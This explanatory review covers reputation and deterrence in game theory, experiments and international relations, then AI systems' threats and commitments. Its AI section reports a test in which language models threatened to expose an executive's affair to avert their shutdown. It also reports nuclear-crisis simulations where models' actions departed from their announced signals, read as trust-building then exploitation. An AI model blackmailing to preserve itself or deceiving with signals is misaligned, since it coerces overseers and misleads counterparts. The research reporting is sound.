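Challengers who had seen a punisher give way were significantly more likely to enter than those who had not. When a punisher had never given way, entry fell after the first round and levelled off from the third challenger onwards. This happened even in the short game, where the theory predicted no such decline. Most punishers built reputations, and Tingley and Walter found that doing so paid off. A fight was worth its cost if it prevented an average of 0.64 later entries. A punisher who planned to give way to all later challengers would gain by fighting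 if this lowered each one's chance of entering by about 9 percentage points with seven still to come, or 21 points with three.

Surprisingly, challengers tested almost every punisher straight away. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a bluffer facing a long series of challengers can go undetected until near the end, but in this experiment the first challenger would usually have exposed the bluffer.

The early challengers had good reason to enter. The predicted pattern of fighting implies that *b* was slightly below 0.8, so a challenger could expect to gain by entering unless they thought the chance of a fight was higher than *b*. Fewer than half of the ordinary punishers fought the first challenger, and even if every commitment type fought, the overall chance of a fight was below two-thirds. Some challengers complained afterwards that the game favoured punishers, so a sense of unfairness may also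 have influenced their decision to enter.

Many ordinary punishers either gave way nearly every time or fought nearly every time. In a questionnaire, several of those who gave way said they did so because 160 points was more than 70, which ignores the later challengers. Others advised fighting until the last move, when nobody would see the result. Punishers learned to fight early challengers more often as they repeated the game, but after four repetitions those with eight challengers still gave way to the first about half the time. When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single challenger, ordinary punishers fought only 8 per cent of the time, so a general taste for fighting does not explain the results.

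Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had earlier used the same payoffs with eight challengers. Ordinary punishers often fought early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no commitment types. Selten's induction predicts no fights in those sessions if challengers believe that every punisher is ordinary. Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's detailed predictions. In another series of chain-store experiments, however, challengers entered on 459 of 550 occasions, and the chain stores that tried to deter them mostly failed.

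Deterrence should be easier when punishment costs the punisher little. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied incumbents that could respond to a new competitor by cutting prices while still covering their costs. The threat of such cuts discouraged entry and let incumbents charge monopoly prices before any competitor entered. A price that still covers costs can be a sensible response to competition, so these incumbents did not need to look irrational.

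### Doubts that people bring with them

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) describes a lending game that may help explain why people fear a punisher even when the experimenters have created no commitment types. A borrower faces eight lenders in turn, each of whom decides whether to make a loan. If a lender does, the borrower then repays or defaults. An ordinary borrower earns more in that round by defaulting, but repaying may persuade later lenders to trust it. Repaying is therefore equivalent to fighting an entrant, and defaulting to failing to fight.

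Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reports that Camerer and Weigelt gave some borrowers payoffs that made them prefer to repay. These honest types made up 10 per cent of borrowers in some sessions and 33 per cent in others. Play roughly followed the theory, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and for longer, than it predicted. Their behaviour would make sense if lenders suspected that 17 per cent of the supposedly ordinary borrowers would act honestly anyway, a belief Camerer and Weigelt called a "homemade" prior. With 10 per cent honest types, this would raise the lenders' starting belief that a borrower would act honestly to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.17, or about 25 per cent. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions with no honest types, and a homemade prior of about 17 per cent again gave the best fit.

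If people bring such suspicions to real disputes, the third view gains support, because a punisher may not have to create the doubt that protects it. But Schmidt points out that Camerer and Weigelt estimated the 17 per cent from a small part of their data, mainly the first round in which borrowers defaulted in significant numbers. A later experiment by Neral and Ochs also counts against the explanation. When they reduced what ordinary borrowers gained by defaulting, the theory predicted that borrowers would behave as before and lenders would lend less. Both predictions failed, and no homemade prior can account for this.

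Camerer and Weigelt's lenders also occasionally lent to a borrower that had already defaulted. In the standard model this is a mistake, because an honest borrower never defaults. In Schmidt's model, everybody believes that chance sometimes replaces a player's intended move with a random one, so even an honest borrower might default by accident. A similar belief led players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma to tolerate a first defection.

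The same reasoning applies to a punisher, whose reputation is the probability others assign to its being a commitment type, one that always means to punish. Suppose that 10 per cent of moves are random, with punishing and giving way equally likely, so a commitment type gives way 5 per cent of the time. If an ordinary punisher gives way half the time, one lapse lowers a reputation of 90 per cent to 0.045/0.095, or about 47 per cent, and a reputation of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A punisher with a strong record can therefore keep much of its reputation after a lapse that would leave a newcomer with almost none.

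Belief in errors stops protecting reputations if players think errors are too common. In Schmidt's version of the lending game, if players believe that chance intervenes in more than about 29 per cent of moves, an ordinary borrower in the second-to-last round has no reason to repay, because the last lender might refuse the loan by accident. Schmidt fitted this model and several rivals to data from the lending experiments. Some fitted individual experiments well, but the amount of error or homemade suspicion they needed varied between experiments. The experiments therefore show that people can tolerate a lapse, but they don't establish how many lapses people will tolerate.

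### Cheap threats and costly punishments

A threat can influence people even if they know that the person making it is not bound to carry it out. Masclet, Noussair and Villeval tested this in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (2013) with groups whose members could contribute to a common fund. Each contribution benefited the whole group, but each member did better by leaving the others to contribute. Before contributing, members could announce how many penalty points they would assign for each possible contribution. After seeing the actual contributions, they were free to assign a different number.

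Masclet and colleagues found that these threats raised contributions significantly. Threats had a similar effect in Dufwenberg and colleagues' two-player game. In both experiments, however, people could punish and sometimes did, so neither shows how long threats would keep working on people who had learned that nobody carried them out.

Carrying out punishments can be a poor way to earn money. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues let people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate, defect, or pay to reduce their partner's payoff. The option to punish increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, because the losses from punishment offset the gains. The players who earned the most rarely punished. This may partly reflect luck, since a player whose partner always cooperates has no reason to punish. The result also depends on players having a cheaper sanction,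 which is to stop cooperating, and a monopolist facing an entrant does not have that option.

People might benefit from punishing if others are watching. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) cites an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When observers could see the responses, people who rejected low offers were more likely to receive higher offers later. The paper also cites work by Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, who found that people spend more on punishing wrongdoers when they have an audience, even one they do not expect to meet again.

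*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of high continuation probabilities* (2017) suggests that a bystander who punishes on somebody else's behalf may be signalling that they expect their relationships to last. Someone who expects to meet the same people many times gains more from being trusted, so they can accept a greater loss to appear trustworthy. On this account, failing to punish would make observers doubt that the person is a good partner, as well as doubt their threats.

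### How deterrence can evolve

Laboratory players know the rules and can think ahead. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether deterrence could also spread among individuals who adopt whatever has worked. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) adds the realistic assumption that learning someone's reputation takes effort.

In their model, a challenger can take an object worth *v* from its owner or leave it alone. If the challenger takes it, the owner (the punisher) either yields or fights. If they fight, each side loses *c*. Taking the object is profitable unless the chance of a fight exceeds *v*/(*v* + *c*). This threshold corresponds to *b* in the entry game. Before deciding, the challenger can pay *a* to learn how the owner responded the last time someone took something from it.

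Suppose that *v* and *c* are both 1, that *a* is 0.2, and that a share *f* of owners always fight while the rest always yield. A challenger has three sensible options:

| What the challenger does | Average payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Takes without checking | 1 − 2*f* | *f* is below 0.2 |
| Checks, and takes only from owners that yielded | 0.8 − *f* | *f* is between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Leaves everyone alone | 0 | *f* is above 0.8 |

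Fighting is worthwhile for owners when enough challengers check whether an owner is known to fight. An owner with that reputation keeps its property, worth *v*, when it meets a challenger that checks, but loses *c* when it meets one that takes without checking. If *v* and *c* are equal, owners do better by fighting when more challengers check than take blindly. Fighters then spread until checking is no longer worth the effort, and challengers leave property alone without checking. If many owners later become unwilling to fight because nobody tests them, checking becomes worthwhile again and restores deterrence. But a population that starts with too many blind takers and too few fighters never develops deterrence, and everyone ends up taking property as a challenger and yielding it as an owner.

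In this model, an owner that yields once looks weak to every challenger that checks, and has to fight again to change that. Berger and De Silva show that always fighting or always yielding is better than fighting some of the time. They also simulated 10,000 individuals who copied their most successful acquaintances, with *v* = 1, *c* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.1. In a typical run, about 70 per cent of challengers came to respect property without checking and about 20 per cent checked first, which prevented most thefts.

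In this model, deterrence collapses when challengers can see enough of an owner's past to estimate how often it fights. With *v* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, a challenger is deterred by any owner that fights more than 40 per cent of the time, so owners can avoid unnecessary fights by staying just above that level. Once most owners fight at about the same rate, challengers stop making the effort to check. Owners that never fight then go undetected and multiply, and challengers start taking from everyone. In one simulation, this happened when challengers could see an owner's last 35 responses.

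This adds a new objection to the policy of fighting just often enough. The policy may suit a single punisher, but if every punisher adopts it, observers have no reason to keep the records it depends on. Pei also found that short memories can encourage punishers to follow through, although his mechanism does not involve the effort or expense of checking records. The objection has less force for a large state or a well-known firm, because challengers will study its record whatever other punishers do.

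### Making an example

Cimpeanu and Han study what happens when punishers advertise their punishments. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. A punisher cooperates, gives up *p* to reduce a defector's payoff by *q*, and gives up a further θ to advertise the punishment. Some defectors are fearful and cooperate with any punisher that has advertised, while the others ignore the advertising.

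Publicity works because fearful defectors cooperate with advertised punishers. A fearful defector earns 1 against an advertised punisher, while a defector that ignores the signal earns 2 − *q*. Fearful defectors therefore do better if *q* is greater than 1, the gain from defecting. They then replace the other defectors, whom punishers would otherwise have to keep punishing. Finally, punishers outperform fearful defectors, because punishers cooperate with each other and fearful defectors do not.

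In simulations with 100 individuals, Cimpeanu and Han found that ordinary punishment raised cooperation only if the offender lost more than three times as much payoff as the punisher. When individuals gave up very little payoff to publicise punishment (θ = 0.01), cooperation was close to 50 per cent even if punishment took more from the punisher than from the offender, and about 70 per cent if it took more than one and a half times as much from the offender. Average payoffs were usually higher too, because one punishment could deter every fearful defector. The main exception was when individuals gave up a lot of payoff for publicity and punishment was highly efficient.

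Publicity does not help punishers against defectors that ignore it. In a population of only punishers and such defectors, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 3, punishers that do not advertise do better than defectors if they make up more than half of the population. If publicity lowers their payoff by θ = 1, they need more than 60 per cent. Punishers that advertise therefore need a larger share of the population to survive, although Cimpeanu and Han interpret the higher figure as a slight advantage for them.

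In the model, punishers cannot advertise falsely, and each has nothing to advertise until it has punished at least one defector. The model therefore gives little support for bluffing. It supports carrying out threats early and in public, which may save the punisher from having to punish again.

### The mantis shrimp's bluff

Animals sometimes bluff successfully. Mantis shrimps defend their burrows with a hard, fast strike, and warn off intruders by spreading the limbs they strike with. A newly moulted animal has a soft shell and cannot strike effectively for some days. In 1983, the biologists Robert Steger and Roy Caldwell reported that newly moulted animals still make this threat display, and that it often drives intruders away.

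The bluff can last because most mantis shrimps that make the display can strike. An intruder that cannot tell a soft animal from a hard one should, as in the entry game, stay away if the chance of a real strike is greater than *b*. With *b* = 0.9, the display would deter intruders as long as fewer than one displaying animal in ten was soft. If moulting took up much more of the animals' lives, intruders would gain by testing the display, and it would no longer protect either soft or hard animals.

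A mantis shrimp that is soft after molting relies on the reputation of its species, so it needs no record of its own. A human bluffer can do something similar in a market where most threats are sincere, but shares that reputation with every other bluffer. The human's bluff is also less likely to work if challengers can look up the bluffer's past or see that the bluffer is too weak to follow through.

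### Do states remember who backed down?

Governments often justify military action by arguing that backing down would invite new challenges, but scholars of international relations disagree about whether it does. Paul Huth studied states that threatened to defend their allies and found that a defender's record in earlier confrontations with the same attacker affected whether its threats succeeded. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that backed down in disputes faced more challenges afterwards. Tingley and Walter cite Walter's earlier finding that governments that built a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists.

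On the other side, Tingley and Walter list Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, Jonathan Mercer, and Daryl Press, who all found that such reputations did not seem to influence leaders' decisions, even when the leaders expected them to. Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the opponent's current power and how much it has at stake. Mercer argues that people tend to blame an opponent's character when it does something they dislike, and to credit circumstances when it does something they want. A challenger wants its opponent to back down, so it attributes a retreat to circumstances rather than to a lack of resolve.

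Evidence from crises can make reputation look less important than it is, because threats that work leave few crises to study. Suppose that 100 states consider challenging a state with a record of standing firm, and only the ten with the most at stake do so. If the state had a record of backing down, those ten and another 30 would challenge it. A historian who reads the papers of the ten will find leaders who cared about their interests and paid little attention to the state's past. The historian may conclude that reputation had no effect, because those papers don't cover the 30 challengers it deterred.

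Statistics on who gets challenged can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose challengers look only at military power. Of 100 strong states, 20 back down in a first dispute, and of 100 weak states, 80 do. Strong states later face a new challenge 10 per cent of the time and weak states 40 per cent, whatever they did in the first dispute. New challenges will then follow for 34 per cent of the states that backed down and 16 per cent of those that stood firm. Backing down seems to double the risk, even though challengers ignored how states had behaved before. Analysts can adjust for the size of armies, but how much a government cares about an issue is much harder to measure.

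Tingley and Walter avoided both problems by assigning payoffs at random and recording what untested punishers planned to do. But their challengers knew almost nothing about a punisher except its record and the share of commitment types. A government can also look at its opponent's forces, alliances and interests. The experiment shows that people learn from a lapse when they have little other evidence. This is compatible with Press's claim that leaders give more weight to other evidence when they have it.

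A lapse should therefore matter more when observers were less certain beforehand. Suppose that an irresolute state is three times as likely to back down as a resolute one. If observers thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the state was resolute, one retreat lowers that chance to 25 per cent. If they were already 95 per cent sure because the state had vital interests at stake, the same retreat lowers it only to about 86 per cent. A retreat over a minor issue should matter less still, since resolute states also give way on minor issues.

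Tingley and Walter suggest that timing may explain some of the disagreement, because reputation had weak effects in the early rounds of their experiment and strong effects in the later ones. They also warn that studying students in a laboratory is only a first step towards understanding governments.

### Letting a small attack pass

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) shows that a failure to punish can be part of a successful deterrent, although both sides of this dispute tend to treat it as either damaging or irrelevant. In the model, a challenger may make a small attack and then a larger one. An ordinary challenger gains *a* from the first and 1 from the second. With probability π, the challenger is instead a committed type that always makes the small attack and then tries to withdraw, but fails with probability λ and carries on to the larger one. The punisher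 loses 1 from the first attack and *c* from the second.

The punisher announces a penalty for each attack. Ordinary challengers consider both attacks together, so a penalty of *a* + 1 for the second is enough to deter them from making the first. Committed challengers attack anyway, but most of them may then leave on their own. By waiting for a second attack, the punisher avoids having to punish those who leave.

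For example, let *a* = 0.5, π = 0.2, λ = 0.4 and *c* = 3, and suppose that imposing each unit of penalty lowers the punisher's payoff by 1. The penalty needed is 1.5.

| Policy | Expected loss from attacks | Expected cost of punishing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes neither attack | 3.64 | 0 | 3.64 |
| Punishes the small attack | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Punishes only the large attack | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

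Waiting deters ordinary challengers just as well and requires less than half as much punishment. Levine and Ohanian therefore describe appeasing a first attack as a sign of strength. This is true only in a limited sense, because in this equilibrium strong and weak punishers both let the small attack pass, so an observer learns nothing new from it. The punisher looks strong because everyone already expects it to answer the large attack.

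Levine and Ohanian also find an equilibrium that fits the usual view of appeasement. A weak punisher, which would lose a lot by punishing, abandons its commitment and lets the small attack pass, while a strong one punishes it. An ordinary challenger therefore uses the small attack as a test, moving on to a larger attack if it goes unpunished and trying to withdraw if it is punished. Failing to punish does lead to a second attack here, but only because the threat had already failed to prevent the first.

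The advantage of waiting depends on a strong assumption, that the punisher can cancel its plan only before it knows whether an attack will come. The expected loss from carrying out the plan is then 0.12, so a penalty of 0.12 for cancelling is enough to hold the punisher to it. If the punisher could also cancel after the large attack had begun, it would lose the full 1.5 by following through, and the penalty would have to be at least that large. A government that postpones punishment is more likely to have time to reconsider after an attack has begun.

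Levine and Ohanian apply the model to several conflicts. In their reading, Neville Chamberlain let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia but was committed to punishing a larger attack, as Britain showed by declaring war over Poland. They interpret NATO's actions the same way, since it responded mildly when Russia seized Crimea but supported Ukraine in 2022. They count Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 as a case where waiting worked, because Turkey did not go on to attack Greece or the rest of the island. Kosovo is their example of the other equilibrium. NATO answered Serbia's provocations with a bombing campaign in 1999, and no larger attack followed.

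These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because almost any outcome would fit. Levine and Ohanian infer a challenger's type from what it did next, taking a second attack to mean that it was committed and the absence of one to mean that it had limited aims. Whether an attack counts as small or large can also depend on the analyst's judgment, since Turkish forces greatly extended their first landing on Cyprus with a second offensive a few weeks later. A government would need to know the challenger's aims in advance to predict whether letting one attack pass will invite another, but in this model it lets the first attack pass because it does not know them.

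## AI systems that threaten, retaliate and forgive

A government has to judge whether another government means its threats from that government's record, forces and interests. An AI system is a program, so a challenger might be able to read it and see what it will do when challenged. The challenger could then recognize a bluff without testing it. If nobody can read the program well enough to predict it, the system can bluff and build a reputation much as people do.

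### Threats in a program that others can read

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes his main example, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

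Cooperation doesn't need a second round here, because retaliation comes in the same round as the offence. The threat also can't be a bluff. A player might prefer a program that displays the threat and then cooperates anyway, but the two programs would then no longer match, and the other would defect.

In the entry game, a readable program that always fights would deter challengers like any other visible commitment. Readable code would also help a monopolist that wants to fight only sometimes. Challengers that judge the monopolist only by its record may need 100 entries to tell that it fights 60 per cent of entrants. A challenger with *b* = 1/2 that can read this figure in the program, and check that the program follows it, stays out from the first round.

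Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because two players who write the same policy in slightly different words each get a payoff of 1. Reading a machine's program may also not be enough to predict what it does. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can verify that the other will press the button its code selects. A punisher could publish a program that always fights but keep a switch that overrides it.

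Readable code also does not settle who gives in. A challenger can submit a program that enters regardless of the monopolist's program, and the two may then clash. Suppose two AI systems compete for a prize worth 1, and each can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the prize. If neither commits, they share the prize equally. If only one commits, it takes the whole prize. If both commit, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits with probability 1/5 and earns 0.4 on average, and they clash 4 per cent of the time.

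The research agenda proposes a more careful commitment, in which each system carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. Any split that gives both more than 0.4 is better for them than choosing at random, so they could commit to equal shares and never clash. But both have to name the same split, and if each demands 55 per cent, both carry out their threats. The agenda notes that the plan fails if the systems use different rules for choosing a split or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

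### Systems that others cannot read

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä doubts that the first highly capable AI systems will be readable in this way. Developers now make progress mainly by training larger systems in more complex environments, and much less by working out how thought works. The resulting systems could be as opaque as human brains and differ from each other far more than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together, so they may be better at convincing others that they mean what they say than AI systems that are otherwise much more capable. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes, for example, that AI systems have no equivalent of the visible anger that can make a human threat convincing.

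Leskelä suggests that AI systems might later redesign themselves to be readable, if being believed brought them enough gains from trade. AI systems would then start out poor at making commitments and become good at it later. But a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before the redesign, and inspecting its new code might not reveal the change.

Opaque systems could instead jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether each of them means what it says. It is unclear how much more powerful this arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä points out that researchers, whose brains have about 86 billion neurons, still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302. Building the arbitrator might therefore take more resources than the agreements it makes possible are worth.

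A less demanding option is to rely on chains of trust. If system A can check B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, A and C can deal through B. But errors add up: if each link is reliable 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five is reliable only about 59 per cent of the time. Leskelä presents all of this as tentative, and no experiment has tested it on systems as capable as those the analysis concerns.

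Opaque systems can already make threats. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests in which language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Carrying out this threat after the shutdown would not bring the model back, so the executive might treat it as empty. But the model would lose almost nothing by exposing him, whereas a monopolist loses profit in every price war. A model about to be shut down also has no later rounds in which a reputation could help it. It would have to arrange the exposure in advance, since it could not act after the shutdown. The tests mainly measured whether models made the threat, so they provide little evidence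 of how often a model would follow through.

### Giving a threat a harmless target

An AI system may be able to limit the damage from threats by changing what others have reason to threaten. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls this adopting a surrogate goal, and bases its account on notes by Caspar Oesterheld. The system commits to acting as if it cared about something it doesn't actually value, and chooses something slightly easier to attack than the things it does value.

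Suppose an attacker demands 10 from an AI system and threatens damage that the system values at 100. The system gives in 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the attacker carries out the threat. The system's expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Now suppose the system credibly adopts the goal of preserving a worthless file. The attacker threatens the file instead because doing so takes slightly fewer resources. The system still pays 10 in 80 per cent of cases, but in the others it loses only the file, so its expected loss falls to 8. The attacker still collects 8 on average and has no reason to return to the original threat.

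The plan works only if the system gives in to threats against the file as often as it did to the old ones. If it refused because the file is worthless, the attacker would again threaten what matters. The system also has to convince the attacker of this policy in advance, which is hard if the system is opaque. A system that adopts one surrogate goal may also have reason to protect it with another. Each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the system could end up giving away much more than with a single surrogate.

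### Automated nuclear retaliation

Kavka suggested that a nation unable to form a sincere intention to retaliate could hand the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments on how people perceive nuclear threats that involve AI. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. This supports Schelling's claim that a punisher gains by giving up its own choice. But the participants were responding to an imagined crisis, and a real government would first have to be convinced that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off.

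An automatic system can also retaliate when nobody has attacked. In the earlier example, the punisher loses 10 from an attack and another 20 from retaliating. A visible device that cuts the chance of attack to 0.02 therefore has an expected loss of 0.6. If a false alarm sets off the device with probability *f*, the expected loss rises to about 0.6 + 20*f*. The device is then better than a sincere threat without one, which loses 3 on average, only if *f* is below 12 per cent. It is better than a bluff that others believe, which loses 1 on average, only if *f* is below 2 per cent. If the punisher lost 2,000 from retaliating instead of 20, a believed bluff would be better even without false alarms, because the device's expected loss would be 0.02 × 2,010 = 40.2.

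### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since replaced all three with newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

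Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, separately, an action. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional pressure to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. Before each turn, a model could see how its opponent's signals and actions had compared over the last five turns, and major deceptions stayed in view for longer.

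Payne counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other:

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range it did so only 27 per cent of the time and went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. The scale may explain part of the contrast. The conventional options lie close together, so a model that announced artillery exchanges (60 points) and launched an all-out conventional war (100 points) would still count as matching its signal. The nuclear options are mostly 100 points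 or more apart, so almost any departure counts as a mismatch.

#### A model that did not act on its threats

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if the other side took a certain step. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually responded with much less force than its threats implied, and its opponents noticed. In one game, Claude had already used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 had gone no further than nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 then threatened to respond to further advances or nuclear use. In its written reasoning, Claude treated the threat as hollow and called for more pressure. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models.

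The reputation models predict this for a punisher that visibly gives way. The opponents' next moves are weaker evidence for the prediction than their written assessments. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, although Claude had acted on its warnings more often. Claude made only 34 threats, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

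A record of empty threats also made it harder to recognize a real one. In a crisis with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only conventional operations. On turn 19, it signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had previously seen GPT-5.2 act differently from its signals, and predicted a conventional attack. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models. Its opponents had reason to doubt its threats, but their evidence came from earlier turns, when it still had time to wait.

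#### Threats and escalation

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of all conditional threats. They did so after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after less than a fifth of those in which a model used nuclear weapons.

The figures for conditional threats don't fully support that conclusion, because the other 73 per cent include opponents that stayed at the same level. A threat meant to prevent further escalation succeeds if the opponent doesn't escalate, even if the opponent concedes nothing. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so the effect of the threats is unknown.

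The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to the difference in strength, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the models were told that they would lose allies or invite challenges elsewhere if they backed down. Threats of a strategic nuclear strike gained little territory until one side had used a tactical weapon, so a model had to act before its gravest threats had full effect. Each side saw the other's signal only after both had chosen their actions for that turn, so a new signal could not deter an action taken in the same turn.

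Even so, none of the models chose any of the eight options for withdrawal or surrender, although they returned their forces to their original positions in 6.9 per cent of their choices. When two copies of Claude played each other, they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. Payne takes this as a sign that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which opponents rated about as credible, played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the effect of credibility can't be separated from that of the models' other habits.

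The simulation also tested how models handled accidents. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Contrition can end a feud only if the injured side recognizes it, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

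Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from other features of the scenarios they appeared in. In one, defeat meant the end of the regime, and in another, the models were told that the side striking first would probably survive. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 twice chose lower levels, 725 and 950 points, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini's remarks about its useful reputation for unpredictability call for some caution, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

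### Retaliation and recovery in repeated games

Simpler games make it easier to see how a model responds to punishment. In an early study, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single bad experience, according to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Later models vary too much for this result to describe language models in general.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about as good as each other at games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed sharply between versions in some model families. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's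 smaller models, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash series.

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a ten-round game, so that round shows whether the prospect of retaliation had kept a model cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, more than 54 per cent of the time up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Affonso compares this with the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which an ordinary player copies tit-for-tat until the end is near. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments.

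A punisher therefore needs to know which model it faces. The threat of retaliation seems to affect Gemini 3 Pro a great deal but to do little to make GPT-5 Nano cooperate, since GPT-5 Nano defects from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates when there is no threat, though Affonso notes that the model may not apply backward induction to such choices. A developer that replaces one version with the next could unintentionally change how the system responds to threats.

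#### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

To end a feud, a player must recognize that its opponent is retaliating and would stop if the player did. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) examines this in a fairly small language model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Chaipat and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every sentence to measure which strategy the model identified its opponent as using and which move it was likely to make.

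Against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly concluded that its opponent always defected. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it became more likely to defect again, which kept the retaliation going. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. It expressed less doubt as a game went on, whether or not its answer was right. It also took advantage of an opponent that always cooperated and so never punished defection. In one game against this opponent, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.

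The model was given only the last ten rounds, which made the feud harder to escape. Once both players have defected for long enough, tit-for-tat and constant defection leave the same record. The model could have told them apart by cooperating. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far and ten rounds to go, cooperating twice in a row against a constant defector loses 2 points in total. Against tit-for-tat, continued cooperation scores 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 27, while continued defection scores 10. With a gain of 17, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is more than 2 in 19, or about 11 per cent.

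### Apologies and what follows them

An apology might end a feud sooner if the other side could rely on it. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate. The table shows what happened when one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised:

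| Model | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

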